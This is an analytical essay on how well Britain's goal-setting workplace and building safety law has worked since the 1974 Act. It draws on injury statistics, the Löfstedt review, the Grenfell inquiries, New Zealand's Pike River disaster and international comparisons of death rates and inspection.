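Spence found stronger signs of an effect in non-fatal injuries. These rose by 1.2% a year in the 1960s and fell by 4.0% a year after 1986/87. They fell more slowly in the United States (3.0%), France (2.4%) and Spain (2.0%), though slightly faster in Germany (4.4%). He concluded, mainly from these comparisons, that the system created after Robens helped make workplaces safer, especially by reducing non-fatal injuries.

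Injuries are much harder to count than deaths. In the 1980s, a minister told MPs that employers were believed to report every fatal injury they had to, but that under-reporting significantly reduced the figures for other injuries (Hansard, *Health and safety*). In *An investigation of reporting of workplace accidents under RIDDOR*, Davies, Kemp and Frostick (2007) matched patients at a Liverpool hospital with the accidents that employers had reported to HSE. They found that employers had reported only 30% of the injuries the law required them to.

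The anniversary article on IPESearch cited a 77% fall in injuries, from 336,701 to 78,222. Part of that fall reflects a change in reporting rules. In 2012 the government raised the threshold for reporting ordinary injuries from more than three days off work to more than seven. Spence avoided this problem for the years after 2000 by using a household survey, which does not rely on employers. For the 1960s he had only official reports, and better reporting probably explains some of the rise in those years, which makes the sharp contrast with the later period less certain.

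### Inspection and motive

The general duties might reduce accidents only when inspectors enforce them, but evidence from the United States gives this idea limited support. In an older review, *Unlocking OSHA's Potential*, Boden reports that American inspections had little or no measurable effect on injury rates. One of the more favourable studies estimated that California's enforcement programme had cut lost-workday injuries by 2% to 3%. These studies tested American enforcement, and their results may not apply to Britain, where inspectors enforce different duties with different powers.

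Britain's progress slowed while the duties stayed the same. According to Spence, the death rate fell by 5.2% a year up to 2009/10 and was then broadly flat until the pandemic. In HSE's latest modelling, the rate kept falling, but more slowly. Of the seven measures of injury and ill health that Spence studied, five improved more slowly or worsened from around 2010 or 2015. He lists public spending among the possible influences but did not test whether cuts to inspection were responsible. Economic recovery may also have contributed. Davies and Jones found that major injuries are 11% to 12% more common in a boom than in a recession, apparently because firms take on more new staff, who are at greater risk.

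Researchers have to study individual firms to learn why a particular manager buys a machine guard or stops a dangerous job, because national totals cannot show this. *Safety at Work: The Limits of Self-Regulation* (Dawson, Clinton and colleagues, 1988) uses case studies in chemicals, construction and commerce, and also covers safety committees and the role of inspectors.

A general duty relies on the firm to look for its own risks, so the firm's motives matter. A manager may look for risks out of concern for the staff, to avoid the cost of accidents, or because an inspector or a union is watching. While all of these motives are present, it makes little difference which one is effective. But if inspections become rare, firms that acted mainly out of fear of the inspector are likely to do less, even though their legal duty is unchanged. The spread of joint safety committees in the 1960s, after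 the government threatened to legislate, suggests that many firms were of this kind. Unions have also lost much of their strength since the 1970s, so workers in many firms are less able to make up for a lack of inspections.

### Deaths outside the series

The official count covers fatal accidents and leaves out disease. HSE estimates that past exposure at work, mainly to chemicals and dust, causes about 13,000 deaths a year from lung disease and cancer, roughly a hundred times the number of fatal accidents. The estimate includes deaths from mesothelioma, the asbestos cancer, which killed 2,146 people in 2024. HSE (2026) expects mesothelioma deaths, which averaged 2,508 a year between 2011 and 2020, to keep falling over the next decade.

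These deaths are a poor measure of how well the 1974 Act works today, because many of the victims breathed in asbestos before the 1980s. The same delay between exposure and death means that nobody can yet count the deaths that current exposures will cause. Surveys of workers' health are more up to date, but their results are mixed. Between 1990 and 2019/20 the rate of work-related muscle and joint disorders halved, while the rate of stress, depression or anxiety more than doubled. Greater willingness to report stress may account for some of that increase. Spence thought the evidence too limited to judge the Act's overall effect on health.

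Most deaths of people driving for work are also missing from the annual count of worker deaths. The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain* (2025) estimates that collisions involving someone driving for work killed 459 people in 2024. Of these, 71 were working drivers or their passengers, and including them would raise the annual count by more than half. The department thinks its figures are probably too low, because the police often do not record the purpose of a journey.

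The series also excludes accidents at sea, in the air and in the armed forces. The national rate therefore omits sea fishing, which Roberts and colleagues found to be 114 times as dangerous as the average job in the 2010s. HSE counts members of the public separately, although section 3 of the Act protects them. Work-related accidents killed 104 of them in 2025/26, not counting patients and people receiving care in England. The number has returned to its pre-pandemic level.

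### Rare catastrophes

Most workplace deaths happen in accidents that kill one person. Falls from height caused about a quarter of the deaths in 2025/26, and moving vehicles and falling objects are other common causes. Guard-rails prevent falls but not gas explosions. A company can cut its everyday accidents to almost nothing while a serious fault develops in its plant, so a falling death rate is not evidence that the risk of disaster is falling.

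Disasters are also too rare for their absence to show much about how well a regime controls the danger. Piper Alpha killed 167 men in 1988, more than all the workers who died in accidents in 2025/26, and no workplace accident in Britain has killed as many since. If the chance of such a disaster were 1 in 100 each year, the probability of 38 years without one would be about 68%. If the risk were five times as high, the probability would still be about 14%.

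Deaths from hazardous chemicals in China were on a downward trend between 2004 and 2016, according to *Relative Risk of High-Danger Industries in China from 2004 to 2016*, until an explosion in Tianjin in 2015 killed 165 people. Because one disaster can abruptly end a good record, Spence left major hazards out of his analysis and recommended studying warning signs such as offshore gas leaks instead.

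### How much credit the Act deserves

The system that Britain introduced in 1974 probably made workplaces safer than they would otherwise have been, but nobody has been able to measure by how much. The evidence for this is stronger for injuries than for deaths, and there is hardly any for disease or disasters.

The 1974 Act did more than introduce general duties. It also gave inspectors new powers to issue notices, led to a single national regulator, and covered workers whom the old law had left out. *Risk, Responsibility and Robens* (Sirrs, 2016) estimates that there were 5 to 8 million of them. Many detailed regulations stayed in force beside the new duties. Because all of this happened within a few years and across the whole country, the national figures cannot separate the effect of flexible wording from the effect of wider coverage or stronger enforcement. They do show that deaths continued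 to fall, at least as fast as before, for 35 years after Britain made general duties the basis of its safety law.

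## The Löfstedt review and the Grenfell inquiries

Official reviews of British goal-setting law seem to contradict each other. Löfstedt's (2011) review for the government, *Reclaiming health and safety for all*, concluded that workplace safety law was broadly right. After a fire killed 72 people at Grenfell Tower in London in 2017, a government review and a public inquiry both concluded that the system for making buildings safe, which also relied on goals, had failed.

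### A review meant to reduce burdens

In the 2000s newspapers ran many stories about absurd safety rules, such as one that supposedly made children wear goggles to play conkers, a playground game with horse chestnuts. HSE rebutted the stories, but *Revolution Blues* (Almond, 2015) reports that David Cameron cited the goggles while in opposition. Cameron became prime minister in 2010, and in March 2011 his employment minister, Chris Grayling, asked Ragnar Löfstedt, a professor of risk management at King's College London, how to reduce the burden of safety law on business without losing the progress made in safety. Löfstedt also became the health and safety "champion" of the Red Tape Challenge, the government's campaign to cut regulation.

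Löfstedt considered about 200 sets of regulations and 53 approved codes of practice. He received more than 250 written responses, accompanied inspectors on visits, and consulted a panel of MPs, employers' representatives and a trade unionist. He found little independent research on what the regulations achieved. His remit excluded new duties, such as one on company directors, and covered only the law that HSE was responsible for. The main law on fire safety in occupied buildings was therefore outside it.

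Löfstedt saw "no case for radically altering" the legislation. In one survey, almost 70% of businesses put legal obligations among their three main reasons for managing safety, while only 24% mentioned experience of accidents. A small business could expect an accident only about once in fourteen years. Employers also paid little of the cost of the harm. A study of occupational asthma estimated their share at 3%, with the rest falling on the sufferers and the state. These figures support critics of the Robens committee who doubted that employers and workers had the same interest in safety.

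### Sound law, poorly understood

Löfstedt thought the main problem was how people interpreted and applied the law. Respondents to his review overwhelmingly supported the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable", but many small firms did not know what it required and risked doing too much or too little.

The rules on work at height show how a flexible duty can cover more of the danger but be harder to follow. Until 2005, construction firms had to use specific types of equipment for work at two metres or above. The industry was evenly divided on whether to keep this threshold, but the new regulations dropped it so that employers would assess falls from any height. Löfstedt thought the injury figures supported the change. In 2010/11, falls from below two metres caused 2,949 major injuries, while higher falls caused 475. But he also reported that very few managers understood the new requirements.

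Many firms did more than the law required because they feared being sued. Employers faced about 78,000 compensation claims in 2009/10, compared with about 1,000 criminal prosecutions a year. Some insurers would not contest a claim if any paperwork was missing, so firms had good reason to write risk assessments that did nothing for safety. Consultants encouraged the habit. Many businesses had their kettles and microwaves tested every year, although no regulation required it.

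Löfstedt wanted regulation to depend on risk (the likelihood of harm) rather than hazard (the potential for harm). This is sensible for familiar products such as kettles, but less useful for a new technology whose risks nobody can estimate. HSE's strict advice on carbon nanotubes, for instance, was based on a suspected hazard.

### What the government enacted

Löfstedt recommended exempting from safety law the self-employed people, about a million of them, whose work posed no potential risk to others. He conceded that the law probably did not burden them much, but hoped the change would counter the perception that it applied where it should not. Parliament made the exemption in the Deregulation Act 2015. Self-employed people kept their duties if they worked in listed activities such as construction and farming, or if their work might endanger others.

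Löfstedt also asked HSE to review its approved codes of practice, which he considered especially valuable to small firms. The UK government (2013) reported proposals to simplify six codes, merge six others and withdraw three. HSE later withdrew the code on managing health and safety, which he had called a key publication that needed a comprehensive review.

The largest change concerned strict liability, under which an employer must pay compensation even if it was not at fault. In Stark v Post Office, a postman was thrown over his handlebars when the brake on his work bicycle snapped. Nobody could have detected the defect, but under the regulations employers "shall ensure" that equipment is in good repair, so the Court of Appeal held the Post Office liable. Löfstedt wanted ministers to review provisions like this one and either add the words "reasonably practicable" or stop people from suing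 over a breach.

Parliament went much further in the Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013, which removed the right to sue for breach of almost any health and safety regulation, whether or not it imposed strict liability. An injured worker now usually has to prove negligence. Previously, if a regulation required employers to do what was reasonably practicable, the employer had to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. The reform therefore weakened one of the outside pressures on firms to act on what they know.

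By February 2014 the government had finished work on 17 of the 22 areas in the review and had revoked 20 sets of regulations, according to Mondaq (2014).

### Did the review serve deregulation?

Almond argues that the coalition government used public consultation to turn newspaper anecdotes into a "common-sense" view of regulation that excluded other options in advance. He contrasts this with the Robens committee's aim of a basic standard in every workplace. The exemption for self-employed people departs from that aim. The UK government's own publicity, *Common sense restored to health and safety*, supports his reading. It presented the reforms as cutting red tape and quoted Löfstedt's approval.

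The criticism applies more to what ministers did than to the review's main conclusion. The government was looking for burdens to remove and had chosen the reviewer itself, but he concluded that the law was sound.

In *Reclaiming health and safety for all*, a progress report with the same title as his earlier review, Löfstedt (2013) was content with most of what had happened. He had worried about a promise in the 2012 Budget to scrap or improve 84% of safety regulations, until he learned that the figure included clearer guidance. He regretted that ministers had not given HSE the power to direct inspections by local authorities. Research he had recommended found that merging the core regulations would be costly and confusing. In its response, *H&S Reform*, the trade union Prospect welcomed his acknowledgement that the government was going further than he had proposed.

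Inspections fell sharply in the same period. Löfstedt reported an estimate that local authorities would make 16,400 unannounced proactive inspections in 2012/13, 86% fewer than three years earlier. Some of that reduction was in line with his advice, because he thought local authorities inspected too many low-risk premises. HSE's inspections had already fallen before the coalition took office, from 75,272 in 1999/2000 to 23,004 in 2008/09, according to Almond.

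Temple (2014), in *Triennial Review Report*, adds that in 2010 the government told HSE to save at least 35% of its grant over four years. The number of frontline inspectors fell by only about 6% between April 2011 and March 2013, but HSE was struggling to keep some of its specialists. In 2012, 29% of its 34 process safety engineers were over 60. Löfstedt had cited evidence in 2011 that enforcement is particularly helpful where the law is broad and leaves room for discretion, so cuts to inspection threatened the kind of law he had endorsed.

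### The wall at Grenfell

Gowling WLG's *Grenfell Inquiry Phase 2 report published* calls the Grenfell fire the worst in a British residential building since the Second World War. It began in a fourth-floor kitchen on 14 June 2017, spread to the outside of the 24-storey tower and climbed to the top. During a refurbishment completed the year before, contractors had covered the concrete walls with combustible insulation and aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely.

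The Building Regulations have mainly set goals since 1985. One is that external walls must "adequately resist the spread of fire", given the building's height, use and position. The public inquiry, led by the retired judge Sir Martin Moore-Bick, concluded in its first report in 2019 that Grenfell Tower's walls had not met this requirement and had actively promoted the fire. The requirement was clear enough for a judge to find a breach after the fire, but it had not prevented the cladding panels from being installed.

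Designers usually worked from Approved Document B, the government's guidance on fire safety, rather than directly from the goal. The guidance offered two main routes for a tall building. A designer could choose materials with particular fire classifications or show that a complete wall system had passed a large-scale fire test.

Under the first route, the outer surface of a panel could qualify by meeting "Class 0". This standard covered the surface's behaviour in a fire, so a panel could meet it despite having a highly combustible core. Insulation and "filler material" had to be of limited combustibility. After the fire, officials maintained that "filler material" included the plastic core of a panel, but many in the industry had not read it that way. The inquiry's final report, in September 2024, criticised both the wording of the guidance and its reliance on Class 0.

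The government had known about the danger for years. In a large test it commissioned in 2001, panels with a polyethylene core burned violently, but officials neither published the results nor tightened the guidance. In 2009 a fire at Lakanal House, another London tower block, killed six people. The coroner recommended in 2013 that the government make Approved Document B clearer, but it had not done so when Grenfell burned. The inquiry found that during the years of the Red Tape Challenge, deregulation so dominated the housing department's thinking that officials ignored or delayed even matters affecting the safety of life.

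### Tests that misled and checks that failed

The inquiry found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made and sold the cladding and insulation. Arconic made the panels, which builders could either rivet flat or fold into box-like cassettes, as contractors did at Grenfell. The cassettes did much worse in fire tests, but Arconic withheld this from the body that certified the product.

Celotex supplied most of the insulation. After a wall containing its product failed a large-scale test in 2014, the company added fire-resisting boards to the next test wall, which passed. It then marketed the result without mentioning the boards. The inquiry found that staff at the testing laboratory, the Building Research Establishment, had been complicit. Kingspan, whose insulation covered a small part of the tower, had relied for years on a 2005 test of a product it had since changed.

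Consistent with the argument from knowledge, these companies knew more about the risk than anyone else, but they used that knowledge to mislead their customers.

The people who bought and fitted the products did not discover the problem. The architect, the main contractor and the cladding subcontractor each assumed that someone else was responsible for checking the wall's fire safety. The fire engineers never finished their safety strategy for the refurbishment. The council's building control department should have caught the problem, but it approved the work without properly examining the design. Councils also competed with private inspectors for building control work, which gave both a commercial reason to keep developers happy.

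Nobody established whether the wall at Grenfell would resist fire on a tower of that height, although everyone involved could point to a document. Designers treated the guidance as if it were the goal, a certificate as proof that a product satisfied the guidance, and the product's name as proof that the certificate applied.

Dame Judith Hackitt, an engineer who chaired HSE from 2007 to 2016, had already reached a similar conclusion in *Building a Safer Future* (2018), her review for the government. She blamed ignorance, indifference, confusion about who was responsible, and weak oversight. She proposed a system closer to the offshore safety case and did not want to replace goals with detailed rules.

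Hackitt also declined to recommend a ban on combustible cladding, but ministers introduced one anyway. Since December 2018 it has prohibited most combustible materials in the outer walls of new residential buildings with a storey at least 18 metres above the ground. This fixed rule took effect almost five years before the new approval system, just as the fixed rule on shutdown valves came first after Piper Alpha.

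### The Building Safety Act 2022

Parliament adopted most of Hackitt's scheme in the Building Safety Act 2022. For all building work, the client must now appoint competent people, including a principal designer and a principal contractor when several firms are involved. These two must plan and monitor the work so that it complies with the regulations.

Stricter controls apply to "higher-risk" buildings, mainly blocks of flats that are at least 18 metres or seven storeys tall. These must pass three approval points, known as gateways:

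- **Gateway one** is part of the application for planning permission, when the developer must show that it has considered fire safety.
- **Gateway two** comes before construction, which cannot start until the Building Safety Regulator has approved the design.
- **Gateway three** comes at completion, and people may not move in until the regulator has approved the finished building.

Once a building is occupied, an "accountable person", usually its owner, must manage the risks of fire and structural failure and explain how in a safety case report. The regulator is also the building control authority for these blocks, so developers can no longer choose who checks their work. Authorities now have ten years, instead of one, to order the correction of work that breaks the regulations.

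The inquiry later criticised the height threshold as arbitrary, because the danger also depends on who lives in a building and how easily they can escape. The fixed tonnage thresholds in chemical safety law had the same problem.

The Building Safety Regulator began as part of HSE and became a separate body in January 2026. The government intends this as a step towards the single construction regulator that the inquiry recommended. The regulator's main problem has been delay. The law allows 12 weeks for a gateway two decision on a new building and 8 weeks for work on an existing one. *Cladding remediation backlog increases 12% as approvals slow* (Loc, 2026) reported in October that approvals were taking 33 weeks. The government was monitoring 4,697 blocks that might need work on their cladding, 12% more than in January.

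The regulator has done better with new homes. Construction Enquirer's *BSR turns the tide as approvals outpace new home applications* (2026) reports that in June the regulator had decided schemes for nearly 15,000 homes in 12 weeks and was approving them faster than new applications arrived.

Developers have complained that they do not know what the regulator wants, and the regulator has complained that many applications do not show how a design meets the regulations. Both problems are likely when a regulator must approve a design against a goal before construction can start. Without an agreed standard, applicants cannot tell how much evidence will be enough.

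Delay can itself be dangerous. Löfstedt gave the example of the Hatfield rail crash, after which speed restrictions led more commuters to travel by car, where the risk of death is greater. Similarly, when the regulator takes months to approve the replacement of dangerous cladding, residents go on living behind it, whereas requiring permission for a new risk at least keeps people away from it while they wait. Simmons (2026) writes in *Gateway Two delays drive up costs and prolong insurance claims* that uncertainty about approvals also delays the rebuilding of damaged homes and raises the cost of temporary accommodation.

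A further bill would press owners to repair unsafe buildings and make it easier for them to recover the cost from others. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Building Safety Bill Tightens Liability But Delays May Persist* expect some of the biggest practical causes of delay to remain. Inside Housing's *How building safety managers can navigate Gateway 3 smoothly* reports that the first new buildings are only now approaching the final check, so there is little evidence yet on whether it works.

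### Whether the verdicts conflict

Löfstedt and the Grenfell investigators examined different laws with a similar structure. Each law set a broad goal that depended on guidance and on businesses that made money from interpreting it. Löfstedt found excessive precautions against small risks, partly because safety consultants sold paperwork to employers who feared being sued. The Grenfell inquiry found hardly any precautions against a deadly risk, partly because cladding manufacturers used misleading test results to sell combustible products to an industry in which few people feared being caught.

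Löfstedt, Hackitt and the Grenfell inquiry also agreed on much of the remedy, and none of them proposed abandoning goal-setting regulation. Löfstedt wanted clearer codes and consistent enforcement aimed at the most dangerous workplaces. Hackitt and the inquiry also wanted better guidance, named people accountable for the result, and a regulator that the developer had not chosen.

The Löfstedt review and the Grenfell inquiries disagreed about competence. Löfstedt complained that the 2007 construction regulations, by requiring every duty holder to be competent, had produced many costly accreditation schemes with doubtful benefits. The inquiry found that the firms refurbishing Grenfell did not understand the fire risks of the wall they were building, and the new law makes competence a central requirement. Löfstedt may have been right about the schemes, since a certificate of competence, like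 a certificate for a cladding panel, can be uninformative. But goal-setting rules are of little use if designers cannot tell whether their designs meet the goals.

The government asked Löfstedt whether safety law demanded too much, so his answer that it mostly did not is stronger evidence than the opposite answer would have been. His remit did not include considering whether the law demanded too little or recommending new duties, so his review cannot show that the existing checks were strong enough.

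Assessments of the British framework after fifty years are similarly divided. Spence's statistical study gave it some credit for safer workplaces. *Work and Health: 50 Years of Regulatory Failure* argues that the system has hardly changed since 1974 and still fails workers. Brodie finds the book's central diagnosis convincing, namely that regulators lack the capacity to do their job because the state has been unwilling to protect workers adequately. The book also covers causes of ill health such as low pay, which the 1974 Act was not written to address.

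Both assessments could be right if the duties became somewhat less effective as inspections declined. If regulators' capacity is the main problem, rewording the duties will not solve it. The Building Safety Regulator has far stronger powers than the building control department that approved the work at Grenfell, but in October 2026 its approvals for work on existing buildings were still taking about four times as long as the law allows.

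## Comparisons between countries

British accident figures cannot isolate the effect of flexible duties. Comparisons with other countries could help if they separate the wording of the law from how inspectors enforce it and from the regulator's staff, money and expertise. This is difficult because most countries differ in all of these at once.

In some American states, state inspectors enforce the kinds of safety regulation that federal inspectors enforce elsewhere. Morantz's *Has Devolution Injured American Workers* compared the two in construction and found that state inspectors used traditional enforcement tools more sparingly than federal ones. Similar rules can therefore work differently in practice, even within one country.

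### Sweden, Britain and the United States

Kelman's *Regulating America, Regulating Sweden* (1981) compared the two countries' workplace safety agencies. He found that their rules were about equally strict, but Swedish officials settled them in talks with employers and unions, while American officials made them in adversarial hearings and then defended them in court. American inspectors routinely fined employers for violations, whereas Swedish inspectors relied mostly on advice and orders to correct the fault.

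Swedish and American law also differed. Kleinman (1984), in *Occupational Health and Safety*, describes the Swedish statute as a "frame law" whose details came from collective bargaining. Swedish employers had more freedom than American ones in how they complied, but they needed the agreement of the plant's safety committee or the workers' safety delegates. The Robens committee had proposed only a duty to consult workers. Sweden's experience therefore shows how flexible duties work where unions are strong, and may not apply where they are weak. Fleischauer (1983), in *Occupational Safety and Health Law in Sweden and the United States*, concluded that neither country would gain from adopting the other's whole system, although each could borrow from it.

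In *The Politics of Safety and Health* (1985), the political scientist Graham Wilson compared Britain with the United States. He argued that politicians and courts set the framework within which safety officials make decisions, and that American government and interest groups were less well equipped for the work than British ones. British policy openly favoured alternatives to legislation. In a 1985 plan, Britain's Health and Safety Commission described legislation as "not to be preferred if other means will do", as quoted in ISRI's American trade magazine article *Enforce First, Educate Second*.

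Kelman and Wilson mainly explain how officials reached and enforced their decisions. They show that a country's politics affect how its safety law works, but they don't establish which system prevents more injuries.

### Death rates on both sides of the Atlantic

American law also contains a general duty, which requires employers to remove recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm, but inspectors rely mostly on detailed standards. Britain has the lower workplace death rate, as we would expect if flexible duties save lives.

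The size of the gap depends on how deaths are counted. British figures omit road accidents, so in *Occupational Fatality Risks in the United States and the United Kingdom*, Mendeloff and Staetsky (2014) removed highway deaths from the American figures, along with deaths from violence and from rail, air and water transport accidents. This cut the American total for 2007 from 5,657 to 3,121. In *Comparing fatal work injuries in the United States and the European Union*, Wiatrowski and Janocha (2014) made different adjustments and compared private-sector employees in the main industries.

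| Compared with the United States | American deaths per 100,000 | Other deaths per 100,000 | Main adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, all industries | 2.1 (2007) | 0.77 (2004/05–2008/09) | No transport accidents or violence in the American figure |
| European Union, main industries | 3.1 (2010) | 2.8 (2010) | No suicides, self-employed or public-sector workers, or deaths over a year after the accident |

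The European figure is slightly too low because Britain and Ireland did not supply road deaths and Greece supplied no data. Wiatrowski and Janocha warn against drawing conclusions about relative safety from their comparison. The British figure also has a weakness because HSE had never audited whether employers reported every death, whereas American officials check several sources for each one.

The large gap between Britain and the United States is unlikely to come from differences in counting alone, and Mendeloff and Staetsky found that differences in working hours explained little of it. But the gap has also grown. The American rate was just over twice the British one in 1993 and three times as high in 2010. In construction, it went from about 50% higher to almost four times as high. The form of the law does not explain this growth, because both countries kept the basic kind of law they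 had adopted in the 1970s. The 1989 European directive did add a duty to assess risks, which may have helped Britain, although many European firms took most of a decade to comply.

Mendeloff and Staetsky asked Lawrence Waterman, who had directed safety at the London Olympics site, why British construction was safer. He suggested a more stable workforce, less "cowboy" behaviour and better rules on protection from falls. The last of these reasons concerns what particular rules require rather than how flexible they are.

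The same directive covered every member state of the European Union, but death rates still differed, and Britain had the lowest adjusted rate in 2008. Wealth accounts for some of the variation. In 9 of 13 sectors, death rates were 5% to 10% lower for each extra $1,000 of national income per person. Poor reporting also distorts the comparison. In western Europe, small workplaces report higher death rates than large ones, but in eastern Europe they report much lower ones, probably because many deaths there go unrecorded.

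### New Zealand replaces its mining rules

New Zealand comes closest to testing how a general duty works without the supporting codes and inspectors. It adopted a Robens-style law in 1992 and can be compared with neighbouring Australia, which had also followed the Robens model.

The Coal Mines Act 1979 once set detailed requirements for New Zealand's coal mines. According to the Pike River Royal Commission's *Proposals for reform* (2012), specialist inspectors visited large mines every week and small ones every month. Managers had to submit their plans for the coming year and get an inspector's approval before carrying out the work. Even under this system, a fire at a mine in Reefton killed four people in 1985.

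New Zealand's Health and Safety in Employment Act 1992 required all employers to "take all practicable steps" to keep workers safe. The Robens committee had expected regulations and codes to spell out what such a duty required, but New Zealand repealed its mining rules when the Act took effect. It did not set detailed requirements for common hazards such as methane until 1999, and the government never approved a code of practice for mining.

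The inspectorate also shrank. It had 20 to 25 staff in the mid-1990s, but when it moved into the Department of Labour in 1998, several inspectors resigned and only two transferred. From 2001 to 2011, the department had one or two mining inspectors at a time for about 1,000 mines, tunnels and quarries. By the late 2000s, it planned to inspect each underground coal mine four times a year, with notice. An inspector spent four to eight hours at a large mine, which the Pike River Royal Commission considered inadequate.

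The inspectors preferred negotiation to formal orders, in line with the department's policy. They made 528 negotiated agreements with coal mines in 2009/10. In 2009 they issued 16 improvement notices to coal mines and no prohibition notices.

### Pike River

Pike River Coal was a new company that had never run an underground coal mine. *Commission's Report* (Pike River Royal Commission, 2012) found that the company obtained its mining permit without anyone checking whether its initial plans were safe. The officials who granted permits did not consider safety, and the company did not need the Department of Labour's approval. A company only had to notify the inspectors 14 days before work began, by which time it had finished designing the mine.

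In February 2010 an internal group warned the department's senior managers that the inspectorate lacked capacity and that another mining disaster was possible. The group asked for a third inspector, but the department did not approve one. On 19 November methane exploded at Pike River. The explosion and those that followed killed 29 men, and two others escaped, according to RNZ's *Pike workers exposed to 'unacceptable risk'* (2012).

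The Pike River Royal Commission blamed the company for exposing its workers to unacceptable risks and the department for failing to supervise the company. It judged the 1992 Act still "generally fit for purpose" and did not blame the general duty. It thought New Zealand had implemented and administered the law badly.

But the commission's idea of implementation included new regulations and approved codes as well as hiring inspectors. It wanted inspectors to assess a mine's plans for its main hazards before operations began. It recommended a ban on placing main ventilation fans underground, as Pike River had done, and an unqualified requirement for a second way out of a mine. The 1999 regulations had required employers only to take all practicable steps to provide one, whereas British law had required two exits since the Hartley Colliery disaster.

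Australia's experience supports the commission's diagnosis. Queensland and New South Wales also followed the Robens approach, but they kept their mining regulations, guidance and inspection up to date. New Zealand had 0.8 general safety inspectors per 10,000 employees in 2009/10, and the Australian state with the lowest ratio had almost 20% more per employee. New Zealand spent about A$19 per employee on safety regulation, while the Australian average was A$30.

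Gunningham, in *Two Cheers for Prescription* (2015), credits regulation with much of the recent improvement in Australian coal mining. He favours combining different kinds of standard. For example, a rule that every diesel engine underground must have explosion protection makes sense in a gassy mine but may be pointless in a mine with no gas. Requiring each operator to identify and manage its own hazards deals with such differences better, provided the operator is motivated and the regulator checks.

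A government taskforce then examined workplace safety across the whole economy. *The Report of the Independent Taskforce on Workplace Health & Safety* (2013) found weaknesses throughout the system, including poor guidance, little involvement of workers and weak enforcement, but no single critical cause of New Zealand's poor record. The taskforce's chairman said the system as a whole was "not fit for purpose", according to Scoop's *Workplace Health and Safety Taskforce calls for change* (2013). The report cited a rate of about four deaths per 100,000 workers, worse than in Britain or Australia, but warned that the figure was unreliable. The national statistics office had already told people to stop using the data while it investigated errors.

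### Whether the model invites neglect

If New Zealand simply failed to implement the Robens model, the Pike River mine disaster is an argument for implementing it properly. A rival explanation is that the model encourages such failures, because a law that makes employers responsible for safety gives ministers who want to save money a reason to write fewer rules and employ fewer inspectors.

The Pike River Royal Commission reported evidence for this view but did not adopt it. The department treated the employer's primary responsibility as somehow reducing its own duty to administer the law. Officials were also slow to write new regulations, partly because they believed the Act worked well without them. The decline was hard to see from outside because the department's reports to Parliament gave no sign that it was struggling to do its job.

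New Zealand's building law failed in a similar way in the same decade. A 1991 Act replaced prescriptive building codes with broad objectives and let builders choose whether a council or a private certifier approved their work. According to Decker, some councils avoided strict enforcement to attract developers. The leaking homes that followed cost an estimated $11.3 billion.

Two failures in one country at one time could also reflect that country's politics. NBR's *NZ culture, deregulation blamed for broken health and safety system* reports that the taskforce named excessive deregulation in the 1980s and 1990s as a root cause, along with a national tendency towards complacency and suspicion of red tape. Australia and Britain followed the same model without cutting their inspectorates as much as New Zealand did, so the model doesn't make neglect inevitable. But Britain also cut inspections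 while ministers were praising its flexible law. The model probably makes neglect easier to justify, because a government breaks no rule if it never issues a code.

New Zealand's later reforms also suggest that better wording is not enough. The country overhauled its mining regulations in 2013, according to MBIE's *Responding to the Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy*. It set up a separate safety regulator, WorkSafe, the same year, and the Health and Safety at Work Act 2015 followed, based on an Australian model law. But the government carried out many of the taskforce's other recommendations only partly or not at all. The Business Leaders' Health and Safety Forum's *A report into New Zealand's repeated health and safety failings* found that the workplace death rate had barely changed in a decade, while Britain and Australia continued to improve.

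In 2025 and 2026 the government pursued reforms to narrow the duties. Under its proposals, small firms in low-risk work would have to manage only critical risks, and all firms would have more certainty that following an approved code was enough to comply. The added certainty could help small firms if officials write the codes.

### Offshore oil before Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 oil and gas escaped from a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 workers. The well leaked for almost three months. American offshore law then consisted largely of detailed rules, whereas Britain had required operators to have safety cases accepted by the regulator since the reforms that followed the Piper Alpha disaster. Norway had moved to goal-setting regulation in the 1980s, after the Alexander L. Kielland platform capsized and killed 123 people. Norwegian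 operators had to run their own compliance systems and get the regulator's consent at the main stages of a project.

A presidential commission reported on the American disaster in January 2011. It blamed management failures at BP and its contractors, and concluded that regulation had not kept up with deepwater drilling. Before the blowout, the crew misread a negative pressure test, which shows whether a well is sealed. Federal rules did not require this test or explain how to do it. This is strong evidence for the argument from lag, since a duty to control the well's risks would have covered the test even without a specific rule. Gunningham cites the commission's report to show how attention to specific rules can leave deeper failures unnoticed.

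The commission recommended adding a risk-based approach for each facility, similar to the North Sea safety case, and creating an independent safety agency. The existing regulator, the Minerals Management Service, collected revenue from the industry it policed and lacked the money and technical expertise to police it well. The comparison with Norway and Britain therefore mixes the effects of the form of the law with those of the regulator's capacity and independence. A better-funded agency might have noticed that the rules omitted a critical test.

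Another objection is that goal-setting regimes have blowouts too. In August 2009 the Montara well off north-western Australia began leaking, and it leaked for more than ten weeks, although nobody died. Australia's offshore law was largely goal-setting, and the official inquiry criticised both the operator and the regulator, which had done too little to check the operator's work. An American safety case regime would have needed reviewers able to reject a bad safety case, which is why Britain had expanded its offshore inspectorate.

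The United States adopted both approaches in autumn 2010, before the commission reported. It issued more detailed rules on well design and testing, and separately required operators to have safety management systems.

### What an inspection achieves

Experiments on inspection avoid many of these difficulties because they compare workplaces under the same law and regulator. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces in high-injury industries that California's safety agency had chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that it had not chosen.

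Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.1% to 17.7%. Injury costs fell by 26%, although that estimate was also imprecise. The researchers found no evidence that inspections reduced jobs or sales, or made firms more likely to close.

The agency selected firms for inspection at random, but the comparison was not a full randomised trial. According to a review by the US Department of Labor, also titled *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, the researchers did not have the list from which the agency drew the inspected firms, so they matched each inspected firm with an uninspected one in the same industry and region. The department rated the evidence as moderate because injury trends in the two groups had been similar before the inspections.

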